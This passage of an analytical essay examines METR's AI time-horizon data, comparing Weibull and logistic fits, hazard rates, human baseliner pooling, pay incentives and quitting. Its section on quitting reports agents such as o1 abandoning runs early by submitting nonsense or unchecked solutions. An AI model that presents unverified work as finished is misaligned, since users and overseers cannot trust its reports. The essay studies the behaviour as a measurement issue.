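T is still the task length at which half of attempts succeed. When k is 1, this is the constant-hazard model. The hazard rate falls as tasks get longer if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. When the task length doubles, the new success rate is the old one raised to the power 2^k. That power is 2 when k is 1, about 1.5 when k is 0.6, and about 1.3 when k is 0.37, so a success rate of 50% drops to 25%, 35% or 41% respectively.

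In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull and logistic curves to METR's data for each AI model and for people. He repeated the analysis in February with newer data.

Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and now thinks agents' hazard rates probably decline as tasks get longer.

Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every AI model. Zhao summarizes the results as a k of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. Ord says the models cluster around 0.6, with little change over the years. In his view, newer models have improved because their hazard rate is lower at every length, while the shape of the decline has stayed the same.

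Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him because, as he noted, a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. But the models all attempted the same tasks, so their results are less independent than they seem. If METR's short tasks include a few that are unusually hard for AI, those tasks will lower every model's k.

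The individual estimates are also rough, and Hamilton warned against reading too much into them. The data can't separate k cleanly from the overall level of the hazard rate. Weak models fail almost everything beyond the shortest tasks, so their results show little about the shape of their decline. Length and difficulty also rise together in METR's suite, so an apparent fall in the hazard rate over time may reflect how difficulty changes from one task to the next.

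The table shows what different values of k mean with the 50% time horizon fixed at 1.5 hours. The last row is METR's logistic curve for people.

| Curve | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 1.5 hours | 4 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 (constant hazard rate) | 96% | 79% | 50% | 16% | 0.4% |
| k = 0.9 | 95% | 77% | 50% | 19% | 1% |
| k = 0.6 | 88% | 70% | 50% | 29% | 9% |
| k = 0.37 (people) | 79% | 63% | 50% | 37% | 22% |
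| METR's curve for people | 84% | 65% | 50% | 37% | 24% |

With k at 0.37, people do far better on 12-hour tasks than they would with a constant hazard rate, but they fail about five times as many five-minute tasks. Whether the gentler decline that comes with a low k is an advantage therefore depends on the length of the tasks someone needs done.

The curve also depends on where an agent lies in the range from 0.6 to 0.9. At 0.9, it is hard to distinguish from the curve for a constant hazard rate until tasks take most of a day. At 0.6, success on a 12-hour task is more than 20 times as likely as under a constant hazard rate, but still less than half as likely as for people with the same 50% time horizon.

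Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% time horizon but only an average 80% one, which is what a low, human-like k would produce. This puzzled Ord, because the model's estimated k was similar to other models'. The overall level of its hazard rate, however, resembled people's.

Noise could account for this. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) put the model's 50% time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from under 2 hours to more than 20 hours. A fitting mistake may also have contributed. Until March 2026, METR's method included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the 50% time horizons of strong models and lowered 80% time horizons in general, which is the same pattern that puzzled Ord.

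### METR's curves already had a falling hazard rate

The finding that hazard rates fall was less of a change than it seemed, because METR's logistic curves usually imply it. The hazard rate is how fast the success rate is falling, divided by the success rate itself. For METR's formula, this works out as:

hazard rate = β × (1 − p) / t

When β is 1, the hazard rate simplifies to 1/(h + t), where h is the 50% time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a β of about 1 and a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes, so its hazard rate is about 1.7% per minute for the shortest tasks, 0.85% at 59 minutes and 0.33% at four hours. A constant hazard rate with the same half-life would be 1.2% per minute.

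The hazard rate falls much more steeply on METR's curve for people, which has a β of about 0.56. It drops from about 1.8% per minute at five minutes to 0.06% per minute at 12 hours, a thirtyfold difference.

Zhao gives a quick way to tell from any logistic curve whether the hazard rate ever rises. If the 80% time horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, β is at most 1 and the hazard rate never rises. If it is longer than that, the hazard rate rises at first and then falls.

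On METR's original suite, Zhao estimated a β above 1 for 15 of 32 AI models, so a roughly constant hazard rate was a reasonable guess in 2025. On the enlarged suite, only one of 20 models had a β above 1. Much of this drop comes from the change in tasks. GPT-5's β, for example, fell from 1.11 on the original suite to 0.79 on the enlarged one.

The slopes of the logistic curves also roughly match Hamilton's values of k. Near its midpoint, a logistic curve falls about as steeply as a Weibull curve with k equal to 0.72 × β. METR's slope for people converts to a k of about 0.41, close to Hamilton's 0.37. A β between 0.8 and 1.1, which covers most leading models up to late 2025, converts to a k between about 0.58 and 0.79. Hamilton's analysis is therefore best seen as measuring the same difference in slope with another curve, and it adds little independent evidence that people and agents differ.

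More recent agents have gentler slopes. Zhao's estimates of β on the enlarged suite are 0.69 for GPT-5.3-Codex, 0.67 for GPT-5.2 and 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6, the last of which is close to the human 0.56. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* had already argued that Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly the same slope as humans.

Failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve, so this may not be a real change in how agents fail. When METR removed Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks, the time horizons it got imply a β of roughly 0.9 instead of 0.6, even though the model's performance on long tasks was unchanged.

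Errors in the measured task lengths flatten the curves too. If a task recorded as 30 minutes really takes three hours, an agent's failure at it looks like a failure on a short task. METR estimated what Opus 4.6's time horizons would be without such errors. On the Weibull curve, the corrected horizons imply a k of about 0.66, up from about 0.5. METR considers these corrections very uncertain, but some of the apparent fall in agents' hazard rates probably comes from these errors.

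### Which curve fits best

The Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well. According to Ord, Hamilton found the logistic very slightly better. Ord leans towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he thinks the data can't settle the matter.

The choice between the Weibull and logistic curves matters little near the 50% time horizon but a great deal at very high success rates. Ord reports that the Weibull curve puts agents' 99% time horizons at about a twentieth of what the logistic curve predicts. Many practical uses need that kind of reliability, and nobody knows how long tasks can get before agents fall below it.

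The formulas themselves give implausible results at that level. With a 50% time horizon of 1.5 hours, the 99% time horizon is 78 seconds under a constant hazard rate, about 5 seconds if k is 0.6, and less than a tenth of a second if k is 0.37. Nobody can read a question in a tenth of a second, so for people the Weibull curve stops being meaningful at some task length above that.

In its March note on modelling assumptions, METR compared a wider set of curves by how well they predicted results that weren't used to fit them. For each agent, METR set aside one family of similar tasks, fitted each curve to the rest, and predicted the agent's success on the missing family, then repeated this for every family. Leaving out whole families prevents a curve from doing well just because it was fitted to a nearly identical task.

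A logistic curve with one slope shared by all the agents predicted best on both of METR's measures of error. METR had first tried moving each agent's slope towards the average, and predictions kept improving the further it moved them. The Weibull curve, the standard logistic curve (which gives each agent its own slope) and a flexible curve with no fixed formula were slightly less accurate, and about equal to one another.

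Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this by dividing the data differently. The shared slope had lower prediction error than separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures.

The result shows that METR has too little data to measure differences in slope between agents usefully, so estimating a slope for each agent adds more noise than information. It doesn't prove that all agents have the same slope, but the spread of k between 0.6 and 0.9 may be mostly noise, and so may the gentler slopes of the newest agents.

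METR's comparison covered only AI models, so we can't tell from it whether people share the agents' slope. It also left out the constant-hazard curve. That omission matters because the winning curve also needs only one number for each agent, which is the simplicity that first attracted Ord to a constant hazard rate. The natural curve to compare it with would be a Weibull curve with one k shared by all agents, and a constant hazard rate is the special case where k is 1.

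A shared slope is consistent with how agents have improved. In Kwa and colleagues' original data, the 50% time horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days. If both grow at the same rate, their ratio stays constant, and so does the slope.

Ord infers from this that agents' hazard rate has halved each time their time horizons doubled. That is true only if the hazard rate is constant, though he says it follows for any survival curve. On a Weibull curve with k = 0.6, doubling a task's length multiplies its total risk by about 1.5, so cutting the hazard rate by about a third at every length is enough to double every time horizon. If k is well below 1, time horizons can grow quickly with smaller improvements in reliability than Ord infers.

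However, the gap between fairly reliable and very reliable would be larger. Ord estimated that, with time horizons doubling every seven months, agents would reach a given task length at 99% success about four years after reaching it at 50%. With k at 0.6, the same calculation gives about six years. Both delays would be shorter if progress were faster.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

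Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. This suggests that success does not fall smoothly as tasks get longer, although it does in all of these curves.

A constant hazard rate can't produce such a flat stretch. An agent with a half-life of 10 minutes would succeed at 87% of two-minute tasks and only 12.5% of 30-minute tasks. A steadily falling hazard rate can't produce it either, because success starts falling again after 30 minutes. If we take these results literally, the hazard rate would have to drop almost to zero for half an hour and then rise.

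Agents' success rates are roughly flat between two and 30 minutes. This is probably because METR's 30-minute tasks are not much harder for AI than its two-minute ones, rather than because agents stop making mistakes in the third minute of a task and start again in the 31st. People spend much of their time on the shorter tasks reading instructions and recalling commands, which may be easy for an agent. If so, human time is a poor guide to difficulty in this range, and the shape of the curve there is weak evidence of how agents fail.

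Nguyen and Fithian could detect the pattern because they estimated one flexible relationship between human time and difficulty for all the agents together. METR had tried a separate flexible curve for each agent, and these did no better than the shared-slope logistic, probably because there was too little data per agent. The shared relationship improved predictions on all 12 measures, though for most individual agents the improvement was within the margin of error.

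Most of the gain came from agents with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. The flexible and logistic curves are almost the same for the strongest agents, so the flat stretch matters more for measuring past progress than for comparing current agents with people.

METR's curve for people falls from a success rate of about 90% on 2-minute tasks to 65% on 30-minute tasks. The curve is logistic, so it would slope down smoothly even if the human data had a flat stretch.

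### Whether the hazard rate falls within a task

Ord describes a k below 1 as a hazard rate that declines while an agent works through a task. But differences between tasks can produce the same curve, as the earlier example of treacherous and benign tasks showed.

This effect can be large. Zhao simulated tasks that differed in difficulty but each had a constant hazard rate, then fitted a Weibull curve to the results as Hamilton had done. The fitted k was 0.53, lower than the 0.6 that persuaded Ord, even though k was 1 within each task. Zhao also proved that a Weibull curve fitted across tasks gives only a lower limit on k within them. If the fitted k is 0.6, k within tasks could be any value from 0.6 upwards, including values above 1.

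Differences between tasks also affect the time horizons. Jonas Moss's model in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. According to Zhao, the 80% time horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether it refers to a task of typical difficulty or to one drawn at random.

Repeated attempts at the same task give some evidence of how much tasks differ in difficulty. If every task of a given length were equally hard for an agent and it succeeded half the time, two attempts at the same task would both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent always succeeded at half the tasks and always failed at the rest, both attempts would succeed 50% of the time. METR's data are closer to the second pattern. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with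 about 60% if attempts were independent and the shared-slope curve gave the right chance of success for every task.

Two attempts at one task carry twice the total risk of a single attempt. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent should therefore succeed twice in a row at an hour-long task as often as it succeeds once at a two-hour task. The equivalent single task is less than twice as long if the hazard rate rises within tasks, and more than twice as long if it falls. Zhao used this relationship to estimate k within tasks.

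For GPT-5 on the enlarged suite, the equivalent task was only about 1.4 times as long, so at its 50% time horizon, two attempts would both succeed about 44% of the time, compared with 37% under a constant hazard rate within tasks. The corresponding k is about 2.2, so GPT-5's hazard rate would be rising.

The results were similar for other leading agents. On the enlarged suite, the confidence interval for k was entirely above 1 for nine of ten agents. None of Zhao's main analyses gave an interval entirely below 1 for any agent. Zhao also describes an anonymous paper, under review in late 2026, that independently used repeated attempts and found values of k above 1.

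These estimates depend heavily on which tasks they include. When Zhao used only tasks with lengths measured from human baselines, the intervals for all ten leading agents included 1. The calculation also assumes that difficulty varies by the same amount at every task length, and that the early part of a long task is no harder than a short task. The second assumption failed in Zhao's arithmetic experiments, where early steps became harder when more steps followed. If the same is true of software tasks, the estimates of k will be too high.

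METR's data are therefore not good evidence that agents become more reliable as they get further into a task, and they don't establish that agents become less reliable either. The same caution applies to people, because METR has far fewer repeated attempts by them and no comparable estimate of k within tasks.

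## Could the gentler human decline come from how the data were gathered?

Much of the gentler decline could come from how the data were gathered. METR fits a single curve to many people with different abilities, which makes success fall more gently with task length, even if no individual's success falls that gently. The slope also depends heavily on a handful of failures at tasks that take seconds. People may also be better than agents at repairing their mistakes, but the best evidence on error recovery comes from agents alone, so it can't show whether they are.

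### The case for error repair

Hamilton (2026) suggests that human success rates fall more gently because someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes will "rarely fail later", whereas AI models keep failing at random throughout. Hamilton compares this to how large animals suppress cancer. A blue whale has about a thousand times as many cells as a person and lives longer, yet whales don't get cancer a thousand times as often, probably because large animals evolved better ways of suppressing errors in their cells.

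Hamilton's fitted curve for people, with a k of 0.37, doesn't support the word "rarely". If the curve describes single attempts, as Hamilton takes it to, 30% of the people still on course after five minutes would fail within the next 55 minutes, and 72% would fail before the end of a 12-hour task.

The argument also has a gap, because repairing errors doesn't by itself make the hazard rate fall. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simple model in which an attempt is clean, contaminated by an error, or lost. Suppose someone makes an error on 2% of steps, and at each later step has a 30% chance of repairing it and a 10% chance of losing the task because of it. Their hazard rate rises over the first few steps and then settles at about 0.5% per step. If their chance of repair doubles to 60%, it settles at about 0.3%.

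Better repair therefore raises the task length this person has a 50% chance of finishing from 145 steps to about 250, but their hazard rate still never falls as they work. In Hamilton's terms, repair lowers the overall hazard rate but does not change k. For repair to explain the gentler human curve, people would have to get better at avoiding or fixing mistakes as a task goes on, perhaps because they come to understand it better or have written tests that catch errors. That is plausible, but it is a stronger claim than saying that people correct their mistakes.

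### How agents handle their mistakes

Agents do have trouble recovering from mistakes. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), agents failed to recover and solve the task in 69.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. Errors also clustered. In software engineering, 40.4% of the steps right after a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of the steps after a correct one.

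Some runs are harder than others, so this pattern doesn't establish that one mistake causes the next. Suppose an agent gets half of all steps wrong in one run out of 20 and 1% wrong in the rest, and no step affects the next. Then about 37% of steps after a wrong step would be wrong, compared with 2% after a correct step. Those figures are close to the real ones, so differences between runs could explain all of the clustering. The same problem affects an older result that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, in which GPT-4's edits to code eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. The edits that failed at first were presumably harder.

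Many mistakes are hard to repair because nothing signals that they have happened. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) found that high-level mistakes by agents operating ordinary computer programs went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps. When six models took over their own failing runs partway through without a hint, they noticed a problem only 20% to 38% of the time. Two of the models had success rates 49 percentage points apart when starting clean, but differed by only 3 points in how often they noticed a problem. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports a similar weakness in Qwen3-8B, a small model that later corrected only 19% of its wrong steps.

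Agents have become better at dealing with mistakes that produce an error message. In samples of failed runs that Kwa and colleagues sorted by cause, GPT-4 had failed by repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 runs, and the later model o1 in only 2 of 32. If recovery from errors determined k, we might expect k to have fallen as models improved, but Hamilton found no such trend. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the estimates of k are noisy and the samples of runs are small. k would also stay the same if better recovery mostly lowered the hazard rate by the same proportion at every length.

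We don't have the same information about people. Programmers also overlook mistakes for hours, and we don't know what share of their own errors METR's baseliners repaired. METR recorded their screens, so reviewers could in principle count the errors and repairs in the recordings.

### Many people, one curve

METR fits a separate curve to each AI model but a single curve to all its baseliners. Suppose the baseliners come from two equal-sized groups, each with a constant hazard rate. The weaker group has a half-life of 30 minutes, and the stronger group has one of 8 hours.

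| Task length | Everyone has a half-life of 1.5 hours | Two groups combined | METR's curve for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 96% | 94% | 84% |
| 30 minutes | 79% | 73% | 65% |
| 1.5 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 hours | 25% | 39% | 41% |
| 6 hours | 6% | 30% | 32% |
| 12 hours | 0.4% | 18% | 24% |

On three-hour tasks, the weaker group succeeds less than 2% of the time and the stronger group 77% of the time. From that length on, nearly all the successes come from the stronger group, so the combined rate falls slowly. Nobody in the example gets more reliable during a task, but the combined rate is still close to METR's human curve on long tasks.

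*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) examines why things that have already lasted a long time, such as books in print for centuries, often last longer still. One reason is that the fragile ones have already gone. In general, if each member of a population has a constant hazard rate but the rates differ, the hazard rate for the population as a whole falls over time. With a wide enough spread, it can fall even if every individual's hazard rate is rising. People could therefore become more likely to fail as they work, even though their combined hazard rate falls.

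The two-group example predicts too few failures on short tasks, but this can be fixed by assuming that 6% of attempts fail because of slips, whatever the task's length. If the two groups have half-lives of 24 minutes and 12 hours, the combined success rate then stays within about four percentage points of METR's curve for tasks from one minute to 16 hours long. This match takes several adjustable numbers, so it isn't evidence that pooling is the cause, but it does mean that success rates at different lengths can't rule pooling out.

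Pooling has the same effect on agents. If we pooled results from two agents, each with a β of 1, whose 50% time horizons were 20 minutes and 5 hours 20 minutes, the slope at the middle of the combined curve would correspond to a β of 0.64. That is not far from the human value of 0.56.

These examples depend on very large differences between people, with half-lives 16 or 30 times as long in one group as in the other. The nearest thing to a measurement of such differences is METR's model of how much successful baseliners' times vary on the same task. If people's failure rates varied by the same amount, and the combined success rate were 50% at 1.5 hours, it would be about 30% at three hours, 14% at six hours and 5% at 12 hours. Pooling would then explain about a third of the gap between a constant hazard rate and METR's curve at three hours, but only about a fifth at 12 hours.

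That estimate is probably too low, since it relies on the people who succeeded. Korenblit, a data science student who analysed METR's records of individual attempts, also found that extreme differences in speed are more common than METR's model assumes. And a person's failure rate depends on the task. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (Filan, 2026), METR researcher David Rein said that METR matched people to tasks by hand and may sometimes have misjudged their expertise. For example, someone might never have used a tool the task required.

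Such mismatches would produce the pattern Hamilton describes. People who lacked the necessary knowledge would tend to fail even on fairly short tasks, while those who had it would do much better on long ones. Combined into one curve, the two groups' results would look like a hazard rate that falls once people understand the task.

### Tasks of the same length that differ in difficulty

Differences between tasks flatten agents' curves as well as people's, as a METR researcher confirmed in a comment on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. They could explain people's gentler curve only if tasks of the same length differed more in difficulty for people than for agents.

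Filan pointed out that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation might take equally long for people who know how, but far fewer people know how to solve the equation. METR's measure of task length ignores this difference because it uses only successful attempts, and Rein said METR tries to leave out how much expertise a task requires. A group of people with varied backgrounds would therefore probably find some tasks of a given length much harder than others.

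Missing knowledge is less of a problem for agents. According to Kwa and colleagues, when METR gave baseliners and agents issues from its own code, the baseliners often didn't know the tools or techniques involved. The agents had this knowledge but struggled with the wider context of the codebase.

On the other hand, task length is based on people's own times. If a task is unexpectedly tricky for people, successful baseliners usually take longer, so METR records it as a longer task. The recorded length doesn't change when a task is unexpectedly tricky for agents, so it should track difficulty for people more closely than difficulty for agents. This would make the human curve steeper than agents' curves. It isn't clear which effect is larger. METR's repeated runs show how much difficulty varies for agents, but a typical task has only a few human attempts, usually by different people.

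The mix of tasks can also make an agent's curve too steep. *How to game the METR plot* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but none lasting two to four hours. Only six tasks were in the longer range, and most were cybersecurity contests. If the model was unusually weak at cybersecurity, the drop had little to do with task length. People wouldn't necessarily show the same drop, because METR looked for human baseliners with relevant expertise.

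### Slips on tasks that take seconds

Failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve for people as well as for agents, and METR's staff failed 5% of the tasks that take seconds. If we assume these tasks typically take five seconds, a Weibull curve through 95% success at five seconds and 50% at 90 minutes has a k of 0.37. This equals Hamilton's estimate for people, and we can calculate it without data on how they do on long tasks.

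Small changes in the slip rate make a big difference:

| Success on five-second tasks | k, if success at 90 minutes is 50% | Implied success at four hours |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.27 | 40% |
| 95% | 0.37 | 37% |
| 99% | 0.61 | 28% |

With a success rate of 99%, people would have about the same k as Ord gives for agents. METR's note cites research on human reliability that suggests people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks, so 99% would not be unusual. The implied success rates at four hours differ by only nine percentage points, which is too small a difference to detect reliably with METR's few human attempts at that length.

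This calculation shows that slips could have produced Hamilton's estimate, but it doesn't prove that they did, because a fit to every task would also use the results between these two points. Hamilton doesn't specify in the post which human attempts the fit includes. If it leaves out the tasks that take seconds, slips on them can't explain the result. Anyone with the code and data could test this explanation by refitting the curve without those tasks.

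Using staff for these very short tasks and contractors for the longer ones probably made the human curve steeper. Staff had relevant expertise and may have been more motivated, so contractors might have done worse on the short tasks. Keeping the five short tasks that METR dropped would have lowered the success rate to around 90%, which corresponds to a k of about 0.27 in the table. The change of personnel and the dropped tasks therefore can't explain why the human curve is gentle, and without them it might have been even gentler.

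*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a slope of −0.40 per doubling of task length, almost the same as the −0.38 for people and much gentler than the −0.58 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. But some of that gentler slope comes from Opus 4.5 being slightly less reliable than the GPT-5 models on short tasks. An agent can therefore have a human-like slope without any human-like ability to stay on track during long tasks.

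### Who attempted which tasks

The human curve would also be too gentle if METR gave its longest tasks to its best people. Suppose everyone has a constant hazard rate, and those who attempt 90-minute tasks have a half-life of 90 minutes. On METR's curve, people have a 32% success rate at six hours. The people attempting six-hour tasks would match this if their half-life were about 3 hours 40 minutes, roughly 2.4 times that of the 90-minute group, which is a modest difference among professionals with varied experience.

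METR matched people to tasks by expertise, so stronger people may have got the longer tasks, though Rein didn't say that they did. Baseliners may also have had some choice of tasks. METR's note says that some tasks had no human times because nobody had been asked or had chosen to attempt them. People who expected to fail at a day-long task could have turned it down, leaving a more capable or confident group to try it.

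Selection might also have worked the other way, making the human curve steeper. Long tasks often require specialized knowledge, so METR may have found it harder to match people to them well. Some baseliners also gave up on long tasks to move on to better-paid ones, which lowers success on the tasks where people seem to do well. We can't tell whether selection made the curve gentler or steeper overall, or by how much, without knowing who attempted each task and how they did on others.

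### What would show the hazard rate falling during an attempt

METR's human curve, like the agents' curves, can't show whether the hazard rate falls during an attempt, because its points come from different tasks. The points often come from different people too, so a lower failure rate per minute on eight-hour tasks could also mean that more skilled people attempted them.

To see whether people become less likely to fail as they work, we would need to know when their attempts went wrong. Researchers could set checkpoints within long tasks, or watch the recordings and note when each person made the mistake they never fixed.

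Even with these times, the people still on course after four hours would be better on average than those who started. Separating the two effects requires the same people to attempt tasks of several lengths, assigned at random. For example, 20 people could each attempt three tasks at each of five lengths: 30 minutes, one hour, two hours, four hours and eight hours. This design would take about 930 hours if every attempt lasted as long as the task length, compared with 2,529 hours for METR's original baselines. With only 60 attempts at each length, the individual curves would be rough, but each person would contribute to every part of the combined curve.

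If pooling is the main explanation, individuals should have steeper curves than the group, and their time horizons should differ widely from one another. If people become more reliable as they work, their individual curves should also be gentle, and most of their fatal mistakes should come early in long tasks. People, unlike agents, can't repeat a task without remembering it, so measuring one person's curve would require different but similar tasks at each length.

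Some of this may be possible with existing data. According to Korenblit, METR's public repository contains the raw results of individual human attempts. If the records show which attempts were made by the same person, researchers could estimate how much baseliners differ and whether the stronger ones got the longer tasks. These estimates would probably be imprecise, though, because there are so few attempts at long tasks.

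## Are paid participants and agents tested on equal terms?

The terms are not entirely equal. METR gives people and agents much the same instructions, computing environment and scoring, but it pays people by the hour, usually stops them after eight hours, and sometimes gives them work outside their speciality. Most of the differences make agents look better relative to people than they would in ordinary work. A few favour people, such as their access to AI tools on the research tasks.

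### Pay

In the 2026 critique *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes the pay rates for HCAST baseliners, who earned $50 to $100 an hour. Anyone who succeeded at a task also got a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time people spent on it. The fastest person got a further bonus of their full hourly rate times that average.

The table shows what someone on $75 an hour would earn for a task on which people spend four hours on average.

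| Outcome | Total pay | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up after 1 hour | $75 | $75 |
| Succeeds in 4 hours | $450 | $113 |
| Succeeds in 6 hours | $600 | $100 |
| Succeeds in 3 hours and is the fastest | $675 | $225 |

Participants who doubted they would finish a task had a financial reason to abandon it. Suppose someone is an hour in and sees a 10% chance of finishing within three more hours. Staying would pay about $80 an hour on average, while starting a new four-hour task with a 60% chance of success would pay about $98 an hour, even without the speed bonus. Participants also had a reason to guess, because an answer with a 10% chance of being right takes almost no time and is worth up to $45 in expected bonuses. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge both incentives.

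Witkin argues that hourly pay slowed people down. Only the fastest person got a speed bonus, so most people could expect to earn more by taking longer. In the table, the person who takes six hours earns $150 more than the one who takes four.

Both arguments can be right because they concern different attempts. People who expected to fail had a reason to leave early, which lowers the human success rate, while those who expected to succeed had a reason to take their time. Because METR calculates task length from successes alone, those slower successes make tasks look longer.

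Participants had less incentive to work slowly if another task was waiting, because an extra hour on a nearly finished task paid $75, while an hour on a new one paid $75 plus a chance of a bonus. But 140 people made 563 attempts, about four each, so some may have had no other task to move on to. Witkin offers no direct evidence that anyone stalled, and METR's screen recordings would have made obvious stalling risky.

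Participants working slowly doesn't change which side is ahead on a given task. If every participant took 25% longer than they needed to, an agent's five-hour time horizon would really be four hours, and the human horizon of 90 minutes would really be 72 minutes. Early quitting lowers only the human success curve, so it favours agents.

Pay may also have distorted some of the estimates METR used when it had no successful baselines. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task its author wrote that no baseliner completed, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the author had recruited. Both of them earned more if the tester reported more hours. METR's data list the easy version of the task as 18 hours long and the hard version as 10. Even so, the growth in agents' time horizons hardly changed when the author reran METR's analysis without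 any estimated tasks. Agents probably failed most of those tasks at the time, so the tasks' exact lengths made little difference. They will matter more for newer agents.

### Quitting

METR discounts many human failures because it attributes them to boredom, interruptions or missing expertise. In the recordings, Kwa and colleagues also saw people give up on tasks that seemed within their abilities.

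When an agent stops early, the failure counts in full. Among the failed runs they examined, Kwa and colleagues classed 16 of o1's 32 and 8 of GPT-4's 31 as premature abandonment, meaning the model submitted either nonsense or a solution it hadn't checked. A baseliner who submits a quick guess does much the same thing.

To see how much quitting could matter, suppose 100 people attempt four-hour tasks. On METR's curve, 37 of them succeed. Of the other 63, suppose 30 quit early and 33 keep trying but fail.

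| Treatment of the 30 quitters | Human success rate |
|---|---|
| Count all of them as failures | 37% |
| Assume one in five would have succeeded | 43% |
| Leave them out | 53% |
| Assume all would have succeeded | 67% |

Leaving out participants who quit gives an accurate human success rate only if they would have succeeded as often as those who continued. The resulting rate is probably too high, because people are more likely to quit when a task is going badly.

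The same correction would help some agents just as much. If an agent succeeded 37% of the time and half its failures were abandoned runs, as in the o1 sample, excluding those runs would raise its success rate to 54%. Excluding abandoned attempts only for humans therefore biases the comparison in their favour.

People and agents should arguably be treated differently, because METR's pay scheme gave people a reason to leave that most jobs don't, whereas an agent that abandons a test might well abandon the same task for a customer. But whether an agent quits also depends on how it is set up. In *PaperBench*, o1's score nearly doubled when it could no longer end its run early and was prompted to work in small steps. METR also says that, to prevent avoidable failures by agents, its staff first try each new model on a separate set of practice tasks, fix problems with the control program, and restart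 runs when the testing equipment breaks.

*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* estimates how much motivation could matter. The figure in the title is the task length at which Claude Opus 4.5's success curve meets METR's human curve, and it is absurdly long because the two curves are almost parallel. If well-motivated people did about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the curves would meet at 36 minutes instead.

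### Expertise and context

Contractors and agents both start METR's tasks with little background, so in that respect the terms are equal. Both are at a disadvantage compared with people who already work on a project. Maintainers fixed issues in METR's own code 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors did. The table adds o1's results for the four issues on which METR timed both a maintainer and a contractor.

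| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's score | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that can't find a file | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 0.88 |
| Change how a statistical calculation weights runs | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 0 |
| Part of an issue that METR split in two | 5 min | 69 min (slightly different version) | 1 | 0.85 |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 0 |

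A score of 0.75 means METR could have used the code despite small flaws. No agent produced a complete solution to the last issue in about 30 runs. Agents should nearly always manage a task that takes five minutes, as this one did for the maintainer, but their failure is much less surprising given how long the contractor took. Kwa and colleagues concluded that contractors' times predict agents' success better than maintainers' times.

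Witkin considers the gap between maintainers and contractors strong evidence that METR's task lengths are inflated. A task recorded as five hours might take a specialist only one. METR agrees that its lengths probably overstate how long an expert would need. But the gap is probably smaller on METR's main tasks, which were designed to require less background than these issues do.

Witkin also expects expertise to shorten long tasks more than short ones, which would mean that METR overstates how quickly agents are improving. The limited evidence suggests the opposite. Kwa and colleagues had contractors try six problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Each issue has an estimate of how long the fix would take an engineer who has spent a few hours with the code. Four fixes estimated at under 15 minutes took the contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two estimated at one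 to four hours took between two and three hours. Six problems are too few to settle the question, but we would expect this pattern if newcomers need a fairly fixed amount of time to get to know the code.

*Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* objects to METR's solution of choosing tasks that need little context. People normally use their knowledge of a project to work faster, so tasks that don't require it take away one of their main advantages. The paper favors tasks that need as much context as ordinary software work, done by participants who already have that context.

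Comparing agents with existing staff would better test whether agents can replace them. Comparing agents with contractors is fair if the question is what each can do with the same instructions, but the results will then favour agents more than they would in most real jobs.

### Attempts, time limits and tools

Each person attempts a task once, while METR ran each agent about eight times per task in the original study and now runs it six times. METR averages the results instead of taking the best one, so the repeats make an agent's score more precise but don't raise it. If the true success rate on a task is 50%, the average of eight runs has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, compared with 25 for four human attempts.

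The eight-hour limit on baseliners' paid time matters more. The HCAST contributor describes it as a cut-off in most cases. If everyone could eventually finish every task, and people's times varied as much as METR estimates baseline times do, a strict eight-hour limit would still make about 21% of people fail a four-hour task, 37% fail a six-hour task and half fail an eight-hour task. Failure rates on METR's human curve are 63% at four hours and 72% at eight, so the limit could account for about a third of the failures at four hours and most of them at eight. Its real effect is probably smaller, because many people quit well before the limit.

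Agents have limits on time and tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Kwa and colleagues set the token limits high enough for success rates to level off, and METR now checks after each evaluation whether the agent had enough tokens. Time limits therefore favour agents.

Agents would do better in a comparison based on equal spending. Kwa and colleagues found that more than 80% of agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what paying a software engineer about $144 an hour would have cost. For the same money, an agent could often have made ten attempts. The extra attempts would help most on tasks where it is easy to check which answer is right.

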